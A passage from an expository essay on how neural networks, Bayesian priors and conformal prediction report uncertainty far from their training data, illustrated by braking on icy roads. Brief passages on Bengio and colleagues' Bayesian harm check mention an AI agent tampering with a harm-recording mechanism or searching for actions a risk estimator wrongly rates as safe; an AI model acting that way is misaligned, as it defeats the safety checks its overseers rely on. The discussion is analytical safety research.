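The first theorem covers networks that learn from many related tasks how to turn a small dataset into a prediction. In Young's experiment, each task came from the two-region construction, with outcomes in region 1 matching the hidden bit *J* 90% of the time. A network received twelve coin flips from region 0 and had to predict an outcome in region 1. The flips carry no information about *J*, so the prediction with the lowest average penalty is 50%, and training pushes every network towards it. Measured disagreement within ensembles of eight networks fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 nats after 30,000, while the true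 epistemic term stayed at 0.368 nats.

An ensemble in which half the networks predicted 10% and the other half 90% would have given the correct 0.368 nats. Training removes this disagreement, because each network can lower its own penalty by moving to 50%. Predicting 50% is reasonable, so a user who looks only at the total uncertainty is not misled. But a user who treats agreement between the networks as a sign of knowledge will trust them exactly when they have no information about *J*.

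Young's second theorem covers linear models with more weights than training examples, where many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. Suppose an engineer predicts stopping distance as *w*₁ times a speed feature plus *w*₂ times a frost indicator, which is 0 above freezing and 1 below. The indicator is always 0 in the summer training records, so changing *w*₂ never changes the training error, and gradient descent leaves *w*₂ at its starting value. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, *w*₂ adds a variance of α² to predictions for a frosty night. Starting the weights with a spread of 1 m therefore gives a disagreement of about 1 m between trained models, and a spread of 100 m gives about 100 m.

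In general, the ensemble's variance at a query *x*⋆ is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2 ,$$

where *P_N x*⋆ is the part of the query that is perpendicular to every training input. A Bayesian whose prior gives the weights a standard deviation τ would report τ²‖*P_N x*⋆‖². The ensemble's variance therefore differs from the Bayesian one by a factor of (α/τ)², and α is a setting that people usually choose to make training run smoothly. Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 models. The median error was 1.9% as α ranged from about 0.03 to 10, with τ = 1. Over that range the ensemble's variance goes from a thousandth of the Bayesian value to a hundred times it, and the two match only where α happens to equal τ.

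If α equals τ, the ensemble of linear models gives the correct Bayesian variance. According to Young, earlier work showed that ensembles become samples from the Bayesian posterior when their starting weights come from the prior and training keeps them anchored to it. The quality of the reported uncertainty then depends on how well τ was chosen.

The exact formula doesn't carry over to deep networks, because they are not linear and their features change during training, but their reported uncertainty still depends on training settings. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, list batch size, weight decay, learning rate, dropout rate and initialisation among the settings that affect how much an ensemble disagrees, and note that people usually choose them without considering the disagreement. Standard advice differs even on whether each network should train on all the data or a random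 resample.

Resampling would address only part of the problem that Jiménez and colleagues describe in their position paper. They distinguish variation due to random seeds from variation due to the particular dataset received, and argue that existing methods never capture both together. They distinguish both from bias, the error that remains after averaging over seeds and datasets. No current method includes bias in its epistemic estimate, since measuring it would require the true answer. In the braking example, networks with different seeds and different summer records could all predict about 40 m. Nearly all of the 279 m error in the ice world would then be bias. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that people should use these estimates in safety-critical decisions only if they fully understand such limits.

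### Evidential methods

Evidential methods train a single network to output a distribution over probabilities, as if it had counted how much evidence it has for each answer. The simplest version of such a count shows what happens when the evidence runs out. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, work through it for a yes/no outcome, such as whether a car skids. Let the prior be worth *a* imaginary observations of each answer. After *N* real observations, of which *k* are skids, the estimated probability of a skid and its variance are

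$$p=\frac{k+a}{N+2a},\qquad \frac{p(1-p)}{N+2a+1}.$$

With no observations, *p* is ½ and the variance is 1/(4(2*a* + 1)). That equals 1/12 for *a* = 1 and 1/84 for *a* = 10, so *a* alone determines how uncertain the estimate is. A very small *a* is worse because, after a single stop without a skid, it gives a skid probability near 0 with almost no variance, whereas *a* = 1 gives a probability of one third.

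An evidential network outputs its counts as a function of the input instead of counting real observations near the query, so it has to extrapolate the counts too. The training objective is also a poor guide to how spread out the distribution should be. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to records of users' clicks, summarises proofs that the distributions with the lowest training loss put all their probability on a single point. The paper therefore adds a term that rewards spread-out distributions, stops training early, and treats the result as a useful heuristic, not an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty.

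*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) explains why the heuristic can look right. It repeats an earlier experiment with an artificial curve and again finds high epistemic uncertainty where there were no training data, but shows that this uncertainty tracks how quickly the network's output converged at each input during training. The values are therefore meaningful only when compared between inputs, and even those comparisons assume that slow convergence goes together with ignorance.

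### Networks that measure distance

Another approach keeps the Gaussian process but measures distance between features learned by a neural network. The variance after one observation is still *s*²(1 − exp(−*d*²/ℓ²)), where *d* is now the distance between features. If training doesn't require the network to separate 5 °C from −5 °C, both can get the same features. Then *d* is zero, and after an observation at one temperature, the reported variance at the other is also zero. Neural linear models also use features learned by a network, but only the network's last layer is Bayesian. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that the usual training of these models can drastically underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce.

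Distance-aware networks, such as the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, constrain the network's layers so that inputs that are far apart keep different features. This prevents the collapse to zero, but it assumes that distance between inputs tracks how much the outcome can change. Water on a road violates that assumption, because a drop of a couple of degrees can freeze it. Lorsung mentions a similar case from materials science, where a slight rise in temperature can take a material across a phase boundary and sharply change its heat capacity.

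### The confidence of ReLU classifiers

The best-known result about confidence far from data concerns ordinary classifiers with no separate uncertainty estimate. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition, a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100% as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. Such a network divides its inputs into finitely many regions and is linear in each. A straight line from the origin eventually stays in one region, where the difference between the class scores keeps growing.

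For two classes, a score difference of *z* gives a confidence of 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Suppose a network classifies stops as safe or unsafe, and its score difference in favour of "safe" is 2 at 5 °C and rises by 0.3 for each degree of cooling. Its confidence in "safe" is 88% at 5 °C, 99.3% at −5 °C and 99.998% at −25 °C. Confidence keeps rising because the slope fitted to the coldest records continues beyond them. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem needs an unlimited range of inputs, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

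Later work repaired this particular defect. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) showed that for two classes it is enough to treat the last layer's weights as uncertain. If the score difference has mean *tm* and variance *t*²*v* when the input is *t* times as far out, a standard approximation makes the confidence approach

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-m/\sqrt{\pi v/8}\right)}$$

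instead of 1. This limit is 83% when *m* equals √*v*, but still 99.2% when *m* is three times √*v*, so the remaining confidence depends on the variance of the weights. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) adds infinitely many further features, which make the variance grow faster than *t*² and bring the confidence down to 50%.

A confidence of 50% is less dangerous than one of 100%. But these results describe the limit of very distant inputs, and −5 °C is only ten degrees from the data.

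### Training towards a chosen answer

Hein and colleagues also proposed a more direct remedy, adding noise images to the training set and training the classifier to give every class the same probability on them. Several methods generalise this idea. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, add random noise to the training inputs and train the network to give a wide distribution on these noisy inputs. One setting determines how far the noisy inputs lie from the data, and another determines how wide the distribution should be. Hafner and colleagues hypothesise that high uncertainty near the edge of the data will spread to everything beyond it, and their experiments support this. *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification* (2023) similarly raises a classifier's uncertainty outside the data by training towards a prior that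 treats all class probabilities as equally likely.

These methods work as intended, and in the braking example the standard deviation they report for cold roads would be the one the engineers entered. A standard deviation of 20 m gives a 90% interval of about ±33 m, which excludes the ice world's 319 m. A standard deviation of 200 m gives an interval of about ±329 m, which contains both 40 m and 319 m. The summer records fit both choices equally well.

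In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) place artificial inputs where data are sparse and train only the uncertainty there, so that the prediction doesn't suffer. Without these inputs, their model's uncertainty levelled off at an arbitrary constant outside the data. In one experiment, they set the target uncertainty at these inputs to the highest noise level observed in the data. For a car whose recorded stopping distances scatter by 2 m, the same rule would give an uncertainty of about 2 m on ice. Lorsung shows that artificial data can raise or lower the uncertainty in a gap, as the designer prefers.

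An explicit target has a practical advantage over a learning rate or an activation function, because a safety reviewer can read it and ask where it came from.

The choice of method family matters less than one might hope. Grefsrud and colleagues compared six methods on three artificial classification problems. Four used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble trained with a loss meant to increase disagreement, an evidential network, and a network that randomly switches off units (dropout). The other two were a Gaussian process and a mixture model. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test data, but the uncertainty estimates from the four neural methods didn't consistently reflect the lack of evidence outside the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond these three problems.

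### Letting the data choose the settings

Engineers can choose the values of *s* and ℓ that make the recorded stops most probable, or the values that best predict stops they have held back. This is the main objection to saying that the prior sets the reported uncertainty, and it is partly right, because the uncertainty then depends on the data.

The tuning can help a lot within the range of the data. Heiss and colleagues use held-out examples to fit two constants for an ensemble of classifiers. The first rescales each network's confidence. The second, *c*₂, multiplies the distance between each network's scores and the ensemble's average, so *c*₂ = 2 doubles the disagreement everywhere. On text classification tasks, the method lowered a standard penalty for wrong probabilities by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. In an artificial example, the networks disagreed more where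 data were sparse, but not by enough, and a large *c*₂ also widened the uncertainty outside the range of the data.

That widening helps only if the disagreement outside the data is too small by about the same factor as at the held-out examples. Heiss and colleagues recognise that the right behaviour far from data depends on the model's assumptions. If the true scores are known to be linear in the inputs, for instance, high confidence beyond the data may be justified in some directions.

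Friction in the braking records doesn't change with temperature between 5 and 30 °C, so tuning a Gaussian process to them gives a very small *s* or a very long ℓ, and almost no uncertainty at −5 °C. That estimate is excellent in the grip world but far too small in the ice world. Tuning makes the estimate worse in the ice world, since a careless guess of *s* = 213 m would have covered the braking distance there.

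Young tests the objection with two pairs of Gaussian process priors. In one pair, the priors differ in their output scale, with a variance of 1 at every input under the first and 4 under the second. Curves from the second prior swing about twice as far everywhere, including where there are data. Twenty widely spaced, nearly noise-free values drawn from the first prior would typically favour it by several hundred to one. The learner can then use the right scale at the query too, and in Young's simulations the epistemic term fell as data accumulated.

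The other pair is Young's earlier construction, in which the two priors differ only outside the range from −3 to 3. There the amplitude stays at 1 under one prior and grows by 0.25 per unit of distance from the range under the other, so at an input of 8 the curve's standard deviation is 2.25 times as large under the second prior. Data from inside the range don't change the odds between these priors, so no amount of such data can determine which amplitude to use at the query.

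Young also tried two priors that differ only in length scale. We can use data to distinguish them, but far from the data both return to the same prior variance *s*². The error bar there depends only on *s*, so learning how quickly the curve varies doesn't help determine how far it might have moved.

Data can therefore inform the reported uncertainty where there are none, but only through an assumption that the same settings hold there. The assumption is often reasonable, for example between 5 °C and 4 °C on a dry road. It is much weaker across the freezing point, because ice can change the road surface. The engineers could drop the assumption by giving some probability to a prior whose amplitude increases below 0 °C, but the summer stops would not change that probability.

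## Whether a Bayesian prior over all theories escapes the argument

Engineers could list every theory of braking they can state and give each one a prior probability, instead of letting weight decay or an activation function rank the possible curves. Bayes' rule then uses the data to update these priors to posterior probabilities, favouring theories that made the data likely. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this remedy for learned world models that are confidently wrong in novel situations. They write that this method, Bayesian induction, can solve the problem "on a theoretical level", though exact induction usually takes too much computation.

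The proposal does fix a real fault. A network that outputs 35–45 m at −5 °C has ruled out the ice world without any evidence against it. A Bayesian who gave ice a prior probability of 1% still gives it 1% after a summer of tests, and so can slow down. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect approximations to get closer to the exact posterior as networks grow or train for longer. But at −5 °C the exact posterior depends on the prior, so more computation only brings the engineers closer to what their prior already implied.

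### Bounds on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop the idea into a check that runs before each action. If several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is correct, the true probability of harm can't be higher than the highest probability any of them predicts, so the check uses that maximum. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to decide which ones to include.

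Their first result is for independent data, where each observation is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. It has three further assumptions:

- The list of theories is finite or countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- The true theory τ* is on the list and has a prior probability above zero.
- No two theories on the list are the same distribution over observations.

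The posterior probability of τ* then tends to 1, with probability one. For a proposed action in context *x*, let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After some number *N* of observations,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tilde\tau,D).$$

The theorem guarantees that *N* exists but doesn't give its value, so engineers can't tell from it whether they have reached *N* yet.

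The second result allows dependent data, such as the record of an agent whose earlier results influence its later actions. It also allows several theories to agree on all observations. The proof relies on the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rising on average as data arrive. This reciprocal starts at 1/*P*(τ*), so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δ*P*(τ*)) is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ*P*(τ*).

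The check ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. Call the kept set *I*. If α < δ*P*(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and in every context,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in I}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D).$$

This is a strong result because it holds for every context, including those far from the data. It requires a lower limit on the prior probability of the true theory. If that probability is 1% and the engineers want 95% assurance, α must be below 0.0005. With α = 0.0005 and the same assurance, the theorem covers the true theory only if its prior is above 1%. However long the list of theories is, at most 99 can have a prior that high, and the guarantee doesn't cover the rest. Engineers have to choose α without knowing which theory is true.

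Continuous quantities cause another difficulty. If friction on a frozen road can be any number between 0.05 and 0.8, a smooth prior gives each exact value probability zero, so the engineers must round the values before using either theorem. Bengio and colleagues note that convergence is delicate for uncountable sets of theories.

The checks were tested on a simulated game with ten actions, in which a reward above a threshold causes an explosion. One hidden vector of ten binary digits determined the average reward of every action, so each reward carried information about the other actions. The prior was uniform over all 1,024 possible vectors, so it included the true theory. A 95% guarantee from the second theorem needs α below about 0.00005 here. With α close to zero, the check rejected almost all actions, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With large α, the check usually underestimated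 the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

### Odds that summer data never change

Suppose the engineers' list contains the grip world *G* and the ice world *I*, with prior odds of 99 to 1. After 10,000 stops on dry roads, the posterior odds are

$$\frac{P(G\mid D)}{P(I\mid D)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(I)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid G)}{P(D\mid I)}=\frac{99}{1}\cdot 1=\frac{99}{1}.$$

The second factor is 1 because both worlds give the records the same probability, however many stops there are.

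A theory that puts dry-road friction at 0.7 instead of 0.8 predicts a stopping distance of about 45.5 m from 25 m/s, while the grip and ice theories both predict 39.8 m. If the distances scatter by 2 m and either the grip or the ice theory is true, each stop from that speed multiplies the odds against the 0.7 theory by about 57 on (geometric) average. Bengio and colleagues give the general rule for independent data. With each observation, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory grows on average by the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The relative entropy between the grip and ice theories is zero on summer data because they make the same predictions there.

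The theorem for independent data excludes this pair, because its third assumption rules out two theories with the same distribution over observations. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues also limit the predictions derived from such a distribution to states and actions with nonzero probability, and braking at −5 °C has probability zero in the summer tests.

Ignoring the assumption would be dangerous. Suppose an obstacle is 44 m ahead on the frosty night. Under the grip theory, ordinary scatter makes the car hit it about 2% of the time, and under the ice theory the car always hits it. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its probability of harm gives 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 for grip and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for ice. The first check therefore selects the grip theory and gives a bound of 2%. If the road is icy, that bound is 50 times too low, and no amount of summer data would correct it.

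The check for dependent data does better if α is below 0.01. It then keeps the ice theory indefinitely and reports a bound of 100%, which is valid in both worlds. But the car must then treat a collision as certain on every frosty night, even in the grip world, no matter how many summer stops it makes. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution first among their open problems. With α = 0.05, the check drops the ice theory and reports 2% again.

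Bengio and colleagues give another example of constant odds. One theory predicts that the harm signal is on when harm has occurred, and another that it is on when a mechanism has recorded harm. As long as the mechanism works, the two theories agree on all observations, so their posterior odds remain equal to their prior odds. They conclude that one shouldn't expect the first theory to win out. They propose using a very small α to keep both theories in the set, so that the system can avoid tampering with the mechanism if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

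Averaging over the theories gives a coherent forecast, with 99% of the probability near 40 m and 1% near 319 m. The interval 35–45 m contains about 98% of the probability. An engineer with prior odds of 80 to 20 would have to include distances near 319 m to reach even 90% coverage. The claimed coverage far from the data therefore comes from the prior.

The true theory may also be missing from the list. For independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, which are those that best match the distribution of the records. These theories may be badly wrong elsewhere, as with the earlier list that contained only constant friction of 0.8 or 0.4.

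### When Bayesians come to agree

Bayesians often answer worries about the prior by pointing out that people with different priors converge as they share evidence. Blackwell and Dubins proved a precise version of this in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains the result using two forecasters, *P* and *Q*, who watch the same stream of data. If *P* gives positive probability to every event that *Q* does, then *Q* is certain that their forecasts of the entire future stream will become arbitrarily close. If *Q* also gives positive probability to every event that *P* does, both are certain of it.

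Suppose one engineer starts with odds of 99 to 1 for grip on ice and another with 1 to 1. They satisfy the condition in both directions. If the stream contains only summer stops, they make the same forecasts of it from the first day, so the theorem holds trivially. But because the stream never includes a frosty night, the first engineer still puts the chance of no grip on ice at 1%, and the second at 50%.

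If the stream continues into winter, the engineers agree from the first stop on a frozen road onward. The evening before, they still disagree as much as they did in June. The theorem describes the long run, but the car's interval has to be valid at the first frost.

Agreement wouldn't establish validity anyway. Two engineers who both give ice a probability of zero agree from the start, and both are wrong if the road freezes.

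### The Bayesian's confidence in his own calibration

A second theorem seems even stronger. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day and learns each outcome before the next forecast. A set of days can be selected by any rule that uses only information available before each day's outcome, such as taking all days with a forecast near 30%. Dawid proved that if the set grows without limit, the forecaster is certain that the proportion of rainy days in it will approach his average forecast for those days.

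This certainty is relative to the forecaster's own probability distribution and follows from coherence alone, whatever the weather is like, which Dawid found troubling. Suppose a forecaster states the median of his distribution for each day's maximum temperature, and 80 of the first 100 maxima exceed it. According to his own distribution, each maximum had an independent 50% chance of exceeding its median, so the chance of at least 80 doing so was less than one in a billion. Yet he cannot coherently treat the run as evidence that his future medians will be too low. Dawid recommended treating one's own distribution as tentatively as an external forecasting system and replacing it when it fails, although he recognised that this is incoherent.

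Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's article, saw less of a problem. He argued that coherence is a very mild requirement, met even by someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This example is also a reason not to use coherence as evidence of validity.

Dawid identified a case where the forecasts are actually calibrated, not just in the forecaster's opinion. The forecaster's model must include the true distribution, his prior must cover the whole model, and the data must determine the unknown parameters in the long run. The last condition fails in the braking example because summer stops never determine the friction on a frozen road.

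Dawid asked whether any coherent distribution could be calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. For any prior, the chance of rain could depend on the day's forecast in such a way that the frequency of rain differs from the forecast. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* retells a simpler version, which it credits to Oakes and to Dawid's published reply to Oakes. Suppose it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. Any forecasting system, Bayesian or not, is then miscalibrated, because it snows on every day with a low forecast and never on the others. Choosing the forecast at random doesn't help if the weather can still depend on the probability announced that day.

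Oakes's construction has little bearing on ordinary meteorology, because weather doesn't react to forecasts. But an AI agent that searches for actions a risk estimator rates as safe is reacting to the estimates. Bengio and colleagues list such searches for loopholes among their unsolved problems.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), turned these self-assurances into an objection to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. When an infinite stream of data would settle a question, a Bayesian is certain of converging to the truth. But Belot gave problems where open-minded Bayesians fail on "typical" data sequences. He meant typical in a topological sense, in which a set can be large even though a given prior assigns it probability zero. He also noted that when there are uncountably many hypotheses, every prior assigns probability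 zero to some topologically large set of them, and he called this a bias that no evidence can refute.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues answered Belot by rejecting the idea that rational probabilities must respect topological size. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, agree and give the example of a fair coin. Sequences in which half the tosses are heads in the long run form a topologically tiny set, but a fair coin produces one with probability 1. They think Belot's better argument is that rationality should at least permit some doubt about converging. They reply to it by building on Elga's proposal to drop the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events must add up to the probability of their union. Some Bayesians can then doubt their own convergence. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, dispute that such probabilities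 count as modest. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry mostly disappears if one reads the theorem as being about large but finite amounts of data.

The choice between grip and ice falls outside this dispute. Belot describes a similar case in which a forecaster has to learn from tosses whether a coin favours heads or tails, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the bias, but if the forecaster thought bias and denomination were independent, the tosses don't change the probabilities of the three denominations. Belot grants that Bayesians admit they may fail here. Nielsen and Stewart also note that the convergence theorem doesn't hold for hypotheses that even infinitely many observations would leave open. A careful Bayesian engineer therefore knows that she can never decide between grip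 and ice from summer stops. That is a real advantage over a network whose ensemble members all agree on 40 m, but it doesn't tell her whether her starting odds of 99 to 1 were right.

### Hume, grue and simple theories

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that inferences from past to future cases assume that nature will continue in the same way, and that experience can't support this assumption without already relying on it. Bayesian inference still needs the assumption but puts it in the prior, where one can at least see how much weight it has.

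Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that "continue in the same way" is ambiguous. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".

The same trick works with the braking records if we define a quantity ν that equals the friction μ at 0 °C and above, and 0.9 − μ below. In the ice world, μ is 0.8 in warm weather and 0.1 in frost, so ν is 0.8 at every temperature. In the grip world, μ is always 0.8, so ν falls to 0.1 in frost. An engineer who expects ν to stay constant will therefore predict ice.

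This matters for priors that favour simple theories. A common choice gives a theory a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the length in bits of the shortest program that states it. Lattimore and Hutter's argument for a universal bias towards simple worlds supports a prior of this kind. Suppose a frost clause adds 10 bits to a theory's length. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 for grip if the programming language has μ as a basic term, and 1,024 to 1 for ice if it has ν instead. Changing the language changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, and defenders of simplicity priors rightly reply that enough data will outweigh this. But that is true only for theories the data can distinguish, and the data cannot distinguish grip from ice, so the effect of the language on their odds is permanent.

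Nobody would seriously use ν, and there are good reasons to prefer μ, which is a ratio of two forces that engineers can measure in the same way at any temperature. But these reasons draw on experience with forces and instruments, not on the summer stops. In *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, Norton argues more generally that any nontrivial calculus of induction needs content from outside itself, such as sensible prior probabilities, and that the problem of choosing priors is therefore permanent.

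A defender can do better by applying the simplicity prior to a broader record. If the data include chemistry, lakes and refrigerators, the shortest theory of all of them already includes water freezing at 0 °C. "Wet roads never freeze" then needs an extra clause, so the prior favours ice. This reply is serious and probably describes how people reason about roads, but it still assumes that this road is no exception. With the braking records alone, the usual simplicity prior favours the grip world, and in many countries its confident predictions would be wrong when the roads froze in winter.

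### Acting on a prior that may be right

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view that a guarantee relative to a model is still worth having also applies to the Bayesian bounds. Anyone who accepts that the true theory is on the list with a prior of at least 1% can rely on the bound in Bengio and colleagues' second theorem, though the braking records can't establish that premise.

A prior can also be correct, or sensible to use, without being certified. Suppose the car has to stop within 100 m on the frosty night. From 25 m/s it can do so only if there is no ice, while from 13 m/s it needs about 86 m even on ice. If a crash is as bad as 1,000 slow journeys, slowing down is worthwhile whenever the probability of ice exceeds one in 1,000. Engineers who put it at 1%, 10% or 50% should all slow down, so they can act without agreeing on the probability. An engineer who puts it at one in 10,000 would keep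 to 25 m/s, and no stop made in summer would be evidence against that choice.

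## What tests on data can certify, and where they stop

Engineers who don't trust their prior can test the network's intervals against recorded stops. Some of these tests give firm guarantees without assuming anything about friction. But each guarantee depends on an assumption about how the test data relate to the inputs the network receives in use, and braking at −5 °C after a summer of tests can violate that assumption.

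### Held-out stops

Suppose the engineers keep 1,000 summer stops out of training, then count how many of the network's 90% intervals contain the true stopping distance. The count is 905. If these stops and future ones are independent draws from the same distribution, a standard bound on sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality) gives 95% confidence that the average coverage on that distribution is at least

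$$0.905-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 1000}}\approx 0.866 .$$

This is a real certificate, and the engineers need no theory of tyres to obtain it. For the same reason, *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) treats estimating a fitted model's error from held-out data as the easy problem.

The count doesn't depend on what the network outputs at −5 °C. A second network could give the same intervals from 5 to 30 °C but output "between 0 and 1 m" for every frosty night, and it would also score 905. Its accuracy, calibration and any other measure computed from the held-out stops would also match the first network's. Testing more stops, or scoring each speed and road surface separately, would tighten the guarantee for summer driving but wouldn't distinguish the two networks.

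The harder problem that Müller and colleagues study is whether data can show that every model in a class is wrong. This matters because many guarantees, including the Bayesian ones, assume that the class contains the truth. Suppose a test uses *n* observations and raises a false alarm with probability at most α, whatever the distribution. If the class is flexible enough to fit *N* observations perfectly, the test raises an alarm with probability at most

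$$\alpha+\frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

For α = 5%, *n* = 1,000 and *N* = 10 million, this is 10%, so the test rarely detects anything. To see why, imagine a world in which only *N* particular cases ever occur. The class contains a perfect model of that world, so an alarm there would be false. A sample of 1,000 cases from it looks like a sample from the original world unless some case appears twice, which happens with probability at most 5%. So even on the support, the engineers may never learn from summer data that their class of networks lacks an accurate model.

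### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the predictions of any model into intervals with guaranteed average coverage. *PERRY* (2025) describes its simplest form, split conformal prediction. The engineers train the network on part of the records and use the rest for calibration. For each calibration stop they compute a score, such as the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual stopping distance. With 99 calibration stops and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest score. If that score is 3 m, every new prediction gets an interval of ±3 m.

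The guarantee requires the 99 calibration stops and the new stop to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true distance exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90%. This holds even for a bad network, though its intervals are wider. The guarantee does not cover a stop at −5 °C, because that stop is not exchangeable with summer stops. The interval there is 37–43 m in both the grip world and the ice world.

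Coverage can also decay without any sudden change. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) trained a classifier on messages from Telegram channels that report on war, to predict which ones people would forward widely. Its conformal coverage, which had a target of 90%, fell from 93% in January to 82% by May, while the rate of confident errors rose from 2% to 9%.

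*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a weighted version for cases where the distribution of inputs changes but each input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. Each calibration score counts in proportion to *w*(*x*), the ratio of how often deployment produces the input to how often training did. The new stop also gets a share of the total weight. Since nobody knows its score yet, the method treats that score as infinite. For *m* calibration stops *X*₁ to *Xₘ*, the share of a new input *x* is

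$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w(X_i)+w(x)} .$$

The half-width of the interval is the smallest score for which the calibration scores up to and including it have a combined share of at least 90%. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that the interval is infinite exactly when all the calibration scores together have a share of less than 90%.

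Suppose 2% of the recorded stops were made at 5 to 10 °C, but 80% of the stops in use will be. A cool stop then has a weight of 40 and a warmer one a weight of about 0.2. If two of the 99 calibration stops are cool, the calibration weights add up to about 100. A new cool stop accounts for 40/140, or 29%, of the total weight, which leaves only 71% for the calibration scores, so the interval is infinite. With 999 calibration stops, 20 of them cool, the new stop's share falls to about 4% and the interval becomes finite.

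More summer stops can't do the same for −5 °C. If a fraction η of the recorded stops and a tenth of the stops in use are frosty, a frosty stop has weight 0.1/η. As η approaches zero, this weight grows without limit and the new stop's share approaches 100%. At η = 0 the ratio is undefined and the theorem no longer applies. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) explicitly assumes a finite weight at every input, which excludes deployments that produce inputs the training distribution can't. An infinite interval is still the right answer in the limit, because an interval that is valid in every possible world must be unbounded in at least 90% of runs.

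Even where the weights are finite, the guarantee is only an average over deployment inputs, as *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* notes, so coverage at a particular input can be lower than claimed. The engineers must also know the weights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the guarantee from a known ratio, but in practice people often have to estimate it. The estimated ratio at −5 °C may well be finite, and the method then returns a finite interval without justification.

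*Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) acknowledges that its approximations bias the weights by an amount that nobody can bound without further assumptions. It also reports an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted calibration points that would give the same precision. A common formula, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², gives about 3 for the 99 stops above.

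### Adjusting the interval after each error

Online versions of conformal prediction avoid assumptions about the distribution by correcting the interval as outcomes arrive. A simple rule with a 90% target widens the half-width by 9 m after every miss and narrows it by 1 m after every hit. After *T* stops with *M* misses, the half-width has changed by

$$9M-(T-M)=10\,(M-0.1T)\ \text{metres}.$$

Suppose the prediction is never wrong by more than 279 m, the error in the ice world. The half-width can't exceed 288 m, because no miss can occur once it reaches 279 m. It can't fall below −1 m, because a negative half-width gives an empty interval, which always misses. If the half-width starts at 5 m, *M* therefore stays within 29 of 0.1*T*. After 10,000 stops, the miss rate is between 9.7% and 10.3%, whatever the weather.

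On the first frosty night in the ice world, however, the interval is still 35–45 m. It misses on 31 icy stops before it is wide enough to include 319 m. If 280 mild stops follow and the interval contains the stopping distance each time, its half-width shrinks back to 4 m and the next frost brings another run of misses. The long-run guarantee allows this because it counts errors over the whole sequence. The guarantee is useful for a forecaster who can tolerate some misses, but a car may hit someone on the first miss.

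### Unlabelled inputs from the new conditions

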